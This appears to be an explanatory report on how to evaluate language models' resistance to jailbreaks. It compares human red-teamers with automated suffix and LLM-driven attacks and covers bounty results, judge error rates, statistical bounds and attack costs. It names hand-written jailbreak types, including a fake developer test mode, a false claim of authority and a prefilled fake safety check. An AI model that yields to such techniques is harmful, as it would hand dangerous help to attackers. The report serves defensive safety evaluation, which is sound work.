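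To test the system, the company offered outside red-teamers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants used the system through a programming interface and were given eight harmful questions to make it answer, along with practice questions and marking guides. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that drew such answers to more than five of the eight questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability.

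| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions at the required level. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is better than earlier versions. At the two-stage version's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability about half the time, and even at the previous version's rate they would do so about 12% of the time.

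Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools. The failure of many paid red-teamers therefore didn't mean that no universal jailbreak existed.

Cunningham and colleagues used automated tests to compare designs quickly, but those tests replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming. They recommend regular testing by people because a developer who relies on synthetic tests alone may tune a defence to a limited set of cases. They don't report comparing people with an adaptive automated attacker, so their advice rests more on experience than on a measured human advantage.

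Researchers also depend on people for strong attacks. Earlier studies mostly used attacks from academic papers, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* relied mainly on red-teamers' work. Each of its jailbreaks is a template that software can apply to a new request without a language model. Once a person has done the difficult work of finding one, anyone who has it can use it automatically.

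The UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared the institute's results for two models released six months apart. Its experts broke the first in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, and needed more than seven hours to break the second. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort, and adds that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

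The improvement was uneven. Davies reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put much more work into protecting against the first category. In a large public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and capability explained about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies concluded that safeguards had improved because companies invested in them, not because models had become more capable.

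These times don't measure human ability alone, because the institute's experts use a range of techniques, and Davies said they build more sophisticated systems as defences improve. If better tools cut the time for a jailbreak from seven hours to one, the model would look weaker even though only the tools had changed.

### What an equal-budget experiment would need

The existing comparisons do not settle the main question because each gives one side an advantage unrelated to human or machine ability. A fair experiment would test jailbreaks on current models and give skilled people and adaptive automated attackers the same requests, description of the defence and access to the model. Both would stop at the first success, and the same judges would mark the replies without knowing whether a person or an automated attacker had prompted them.

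Each person and each automated run would get the same number of queries per request. The organisers would compare one person with one run, and a group of ten people with ten independent runs. They would also record time and cost, since the same number of queries can take a person a day and a program a few minutes.

Detecting a difference as small as the one between 69% and 75% would take nearly 900 requests per side if the two sides attacked separate sets. It would take fewer if both sides attacked the same requests, but 29 would still be far too few.

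Equal budgets would show which side is more efficient, but not whether people can find weaknesses that automation never will. To test that, the organisers would keep raising the automated budget on the requests that only people had broken. Let R(B) be the share of all requests that people broke and that automated attackers still can't break with B queries each. If R(B) falls towards zero as B grows, automation can find those weaknesses too, but needs more queries. If it levels off well above zero, even with fresh starts and several kinds of attacker, people are finding weaknesses that those attackers miss. That result would hold only for the attackers tested, since a new one might break the remaining requests.

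## How a safety evaluation should combine attack methods

Developers can't wait for an experiment like that before deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. How they would spend the testing budget depends on which of the three views they hold. Those who distrust automated tests would pay skilled testers to hold long conversations with the model, while those who distrust manual tests would run automated searches for attacks with access to the model's weights. Those who blame the counting rules would settle the rules first, because nobody can interpret the results of more attacks, of either kind, unless those results are comparable.

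An evaluator with a limited budget may have to choose among these recommendations, but they don't contradict one another. A working jailbreak is a real weakness no matter who found it, so adding a method can raise the ensemble ASR but never lower it. Supporters of all three views also object to the common practice of running one standard attack with default settings and publishing a single percentage.

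### Deciding what to test

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the threat model precisely, since it determines what a result means. The developer of a closed model may still want to run a white-box search on it, but should report the result separately from the results of attacks that customers could carry out.

The evaluator also needs requests that the model clearly should refuse. The research nonprofit FAR.AI built *ClearHarm*, a set of such requests, because many existing benchmarks treat medical advice and extreme political opinions as harmful, although developers may reasonably allow both.

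Timm and colleagues, also of FAR.AI, applied a stricter test to half of the 360 requests in their AI Security Leaderboard. Two outside experts rated each request, partly on whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing what it asked for. A question about how to buy a gun in order to shoot into a crowd would fail, because only the stated purpose makes it harmful.

People often get past a refusal by hiding the purpose of a request, while GCG leaves the request's wording unchanged. If the purpose was the only harmful part, a person who hides it gets information that the model could properly give to anyone. A judge may still count the answer as a successful jailbreak, which would exaggerate the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks when they are compared with GCG.

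The evaluator should also send each request several times without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues want new jailbreaks to beat this baseline. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times to simulate a user who keeps asking.

### Choosing the attacks

The evaluation should include an algorithmic search, an LLM-driven attack that can hold a conversation, and attacks by skilled people. The evaluators should tailor each attack to how the defence works and allow time to adapt it. They should also try every attack that worked on the undefended model, because a new search against the defended model can be less effective than reusing those attacks, as happened in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini.

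A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing models. Scale Labs reports that its red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts in one such set without targeting any particular model, so that the set would not favour one model over another. But a fixed set can't show what those red-teamers would have found after seeing how a particular model refused. An evaluator can use fixed prompts to rank models and adaptive attacks to find out how vulnerable each one is.

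A safety evaluation should report results for single messages and conversations separately. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The two tests ranked the models differently. Every model failed some of the multi-turn attacks, and the lowest attack success rate Cisco reported was 7.89%.

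Automated searches should also be rewarded for finding different kinds of weakness. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that their search produced variations on the same template unless they rewarded variety. With that reward, it found 47 weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The researchers were looking for failures such as deception and data leaks, so these figures don't show whether automated search or human experts would find more jailbreaks.

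### Recording and judging the results

An evaluator should save every prompt, reply, model setting and verdict, including those from failed attempts and abandoned conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to correct their comparisons. With a full record, anyone can calculate the success rate after one attempt or a hundred, for one tester or a group, and can rescore the replies later with a better judge.

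Evaluators should check the judge on a sample of replies from each attack and each model, since its error rates can differ between them. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 replies, and they report its error rates by model and subject area but not by jailbreak technique. Their judge counts a reply as a success only if it helps with the request, stays on topic and contains at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. It wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

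The missed successes could affect their main results, because they call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in an area. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on all the biology requests would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses can't be that uniform, since ten jailbreaks passed the threshold for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. But the absence of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

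Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors are similar enough across models not to affect the ranking. This is probably true of the Grok and Gemini models they checked, where the judge missed 23.0% and 24.7% of the successes. Their sample from the most resistant models contained no real successes, so it can't show what share the judge would miss on those models.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests a model on 200 harmful requests with three methods, gives each method a fixed budget, and checks the verdicts by hand.

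| Method | Requests broken | Success rate | Broken by this method alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed suffixes | 12 | 6% | 4 |
| LLM-driven attack | 50 | 25% | 16 |
| People | 90 | 45% | 53 |
| At least one method | 110 | 55% | |

The three success rates add up to 76%, but the ensemble ASR is only 55% because more than one method succeeded on some requests. The LLM-driven attack and the human attackers together succeeded on 106 requests, so both succeeded on 34 of them (50 + 90 − 106). Suffix attacks added four more, for a total of 110.

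An evaluator should publish the separate rates alongside the combined 55%, because the combined rate alone doesn't show that people found most of the weaknesses. Readers also need both to tell how much the methods overlapped. The last column is useful for planning the next evaluation. Leaving out people would have reduced the total from 110 broken requests to 57, while leaving out suffixes would have reduced it only to 106.

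The overlap also suggests that some requests were easier for both the LLM-driven attack and the people. If their successes were unrelated, the two methods would have broken about 22 or 23 of the same requests (25% of 90), but they had 34 in common. The suffixes broke too few requests for a similar comparison to be useful.

The evaluation should keep the suffix attack even though it added only four requests, because all four might concern the same dangerous subject, or a longer search might break many more. Those four also need an especially careful check. Suffixes failed on 188 requests, and a judge that counted 2% of those failures as successes would add about four false ones. False positives from every method accumulate in the ensemble ASR, so adding a method with a poor judge can make a model look less safe than it is.

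With 200 requests, the margin of error on the 55% is about seven percentage points either way. This margin accounts only for which requests were chosen, and the 55% is still a lower limit on the model's vulnerability.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose the suffix attack had broken none of the 200 requests. Its true success rate could still be above zero, since an attack that works on 1% of requests would fail on all 200 about 13% of the time. The usual upper bound is the success rate p at which a result of zero would have only a 5% chance:

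(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 1.5%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of requests closely approximates the solution, so an evaluator would need about 3,000 requests to lower the bound to 0.1%.

This bound applies only to the same attack with the same budget, on requests chosen in the same way, so it doesn't cover human attackers, other algorithms or a longer search. For example, CYGNET's developers reported that their automated attacks succeeded on none of 240 requests, which gives an upper bound of about 1.25% on those attacks' success rate, but people broke the model on 70.4% of the same requests.

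The bound also holds only if the judge detects every success. If it missed 23.6% of them, as in FAR.AI's sample, the upper bound for 200 requests would rise from 1.5% to about 2%.

### When suffixes fail and people succeed

If human attackers break a model that resists a suffix attack, the evaluator should run the same suffix attack on a control, ideally the same model without the defence. If the attack also fails on the control, the search may be too weak or badly configured, and its failure against the defended model is little evidence that the defence works. If it succeeds on the control, the evaluator should expand the attack on the defended model by using longer suffixes, more rounds, several starting points and more than one reply to each finished prompt. Changing the search's target may also help, as it did against the circuit-breaker defence RR.

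If the success rate climbs with the search budget, the defence makes suffixes harder to find but doesn't remove the weakness. If it stays near zero while the control remains easy to break, the defence probably does stop this kind of search, and the people writing jailbreaks by hand are exploiting a different weakness. The developer should then study their conversations instead of adding more protection against suffixes.

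Two evaluations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a current open model, reached very different results. The cloud company Ubicloud gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resisting GCG and PAIR prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests.

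| Hand-written jailbreak | Attacker's time | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that imitates a developer test mode | 15 minutes | User's message | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt | 99.6% |
| False safety check placed at the start of the reply | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the reply | 99.6% |

The test-mode prompt had circulated on social media as a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. JailbreakBench distributes attack prompts computed for other models. If Ubicloud used those, its result shows only that they transferred poorly. Running a new GCG search on DeepSeek's public weights would be a much better test of whether the model resists suffix attacks.

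### When suffixes succeed and people fail

If automated suffixes break a model that hand-written jailbreaks don't, the evaluator should ask whether real attackers have the access needed to find those suffixes. They do if the model's weights are public. For a closed model, the evaluator should test whether a suffix computed on another model works through the interface customers use, with all the usual filters running.

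The human testers may also have been the weak part of the evaluation, so they need a control too, such as an older model with known jailbreaks that a skilled tester should be able to break in the time allowed. They should then get more time on the requests where suffix attacks succeeded, since the evaluator already knows the model can comply with those.

Recruiting attackers from the public is risky because a small group may include nobody who can break a model. In the November 2026 competition listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. About 22% of randomly chosen groups of five would have contained nobody who succeeded. The participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each over 12 days, so some of them probably used scripts. An evaluator who wants a purely human result has to ask participants whether they did.

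Safety training can cause this kind of disagreement. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Alibaba's small model Qwen3 4B with a version given extra safety training on readable adversarial prompts. Each attack had up to ten steps per HarmBench request. The extra training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and the rate for a set of hand-written templates from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rate rose from 36% to 67%. Someone who tested only readable prompts would have concluded that the training made the model somewhat safer.

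Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that suffixes fall outside the range of text the training covered. That would explain why the training didn't stop GCG, but not why GCG did better afterwards. Their search was also very short, with ten rounds of 128 candidates, or 1,280 trials, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. A full search might narrow or reverse the difference.

### Cost as a common scale

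An evaluator could compare different methods by asking what each successful attack costs. Security engineers already judge a system by the effort needed to break it, which they call its work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations that each attack uses. Running a language model once takes roughly

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. A GCG round with 128 candidates takes about 131 such runs, including the gradient calculation. They add up the operations for the target, the judge and any attacker model, then report how many an attack needs, on average per request, to break half of the requests.

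On the final version of Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation as the hand-written templates, and PAIR needed about three times as much. A comparison that gives each attack ten steps and treats all steps as equal does not show these differences.

However, counting operations can make a model look more secure just because it is larger. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests with Qwen2.5 7B as with the 0.5B version. The 7B version has about 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as many operations. Most of the increase therefore came from the extra computation needed to run the larger model, not from stronger refusals. But GCG's success rate after ten rounds was also lower on the 7B version, at 73% compared with 99%.

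The method can't measure human effort, because thinking and typing use no computer operations. It also counts the judge's computation, which by its formula makes up most of the total for a template attack, although a real attacker might read the replies instead of using a judge.

Money can cover both people and computers. Timm and colleagues estimate what it would cost an attacker with their toolkit to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, keeps it only if it works on at least four, and then tests it on about 95 more. The expected cost is roughly

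cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

with an increase if the successful combinations are near-duplicates, since finding one of them is then harder than their number suggests. Screening out weak combinations early saves a lot of money. For chemical weapons requests to Grok 4.5, it cuts the estimate from $719 to $102.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses a simpler measure that divides total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for cyberattacks, its weakest area. The more detailed formula gives $206 for cyberattacks, which makes it the strongest of the four areas in which random search broke Grok. Both measures rank the models in the same order, but they could lead a developer to fix different areas first.

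At the other end of the range, the announcement says that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Like the 1.5% above, this is a bound that depends on how much FAR.AI searched. Grok 4.5 has the same lower bound for biology, where the search also found no universal jailbreak, so the figure doesn't show that Claude and GPT are hundreds of times harder to break than Grok in every area. It also doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model.

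The dollar estimates leave out the work of building the toolkit, and they depend on what each company charges, so if two models were equally vulnerable, the one with higher prices would appear safer. The estimates also don't account for the chance that a company notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account, which would hinder a long search more than a single well-chosen prompt.

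A jailbreak also costs much less to use once someone has published it. Struppek and colleagues needed only 15 minutes for their most successful attack on DeepSeek because someone else had already written it. For these reasons, evaluators should report the number of queries, the computing time and the hours of human work alongside any dollar figure, so that readers can apply their own assumptions.

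### What current evaluations leave out

Independent testers now publish safety results for many models, but their tests cover different attacks. Besides the tests by FAR.AI and Gray Swan, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that combines results on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced an early version of an industry jailbreak benchmark.

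| Evaluation | Attacks used | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard (Timm and colleagues) | Combinations of 67 fixed techniques | GCG and all other attacks that adapt to the target |
| DeepSeek test (Struppek and colleagues) | Three hand-written jailbreaks | Computed suffixes and LLM-driven attacks |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, with competitions as a source | Its overview mentions no computed suffixes |
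| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Common adversarial techniques | More sophisticated techniques, planned for later versions |
| Jailbreak benchmark v0.5 (MLCommons) | Public jailbreaks, including role play and encoding | New attacks and attacks adapted to each model |

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search for every request and model would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the most resistant models, where fixed techniques plateau. Their leaderboard therefore distinguishes weak models from stronger ones well, but it can't show which of the strongest models is safer. A single experienced red-teamer also designed all 500 expert-guided jailbreaks, so another expert might have found different weaknesses.

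Gray Swan's tests are more useful for comparing strong models, because they give rates above zero. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who kept trying would be more likely to succeed.

MLCommons measures the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary harmful requests and its score under attack. Across 39 text models, the average score was 19.81 percentage points lower under attack. Using the same judge for both tests makes the comparison fairer, as long as the judge is equally accurate on ordinary replies and replies to jailbreaks. But the benchmark relies on widely shared attacks, so a developer could improve a model's score by training it to recognise those prompts.

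The Artificial Analysis index also tests open and closed models under different conditions. It runs closed models through their developers' services, including any built-in filters, but runs open models without separate safety classifiers. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a lower score for an open model doesn't necessarily mean its refusal training is worse.

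Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. According to FAR.AI's announcement, companies usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare a new model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show improvement, but not whether the model is safe enough or how it compares with a competitor's. Davies has said that system cards, academic papers and social media posts give conflicting impressions of how hard models are to jailbreak. Readers can't resolve those conflicts without knowing the attacks, budgets and rules for success used in each source.

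Only the developer of a closed model can run a gradient-based search on it. The developer could run the search on the model alone and again with all filters in place, then publish both results in the system card beside those of its human testers.
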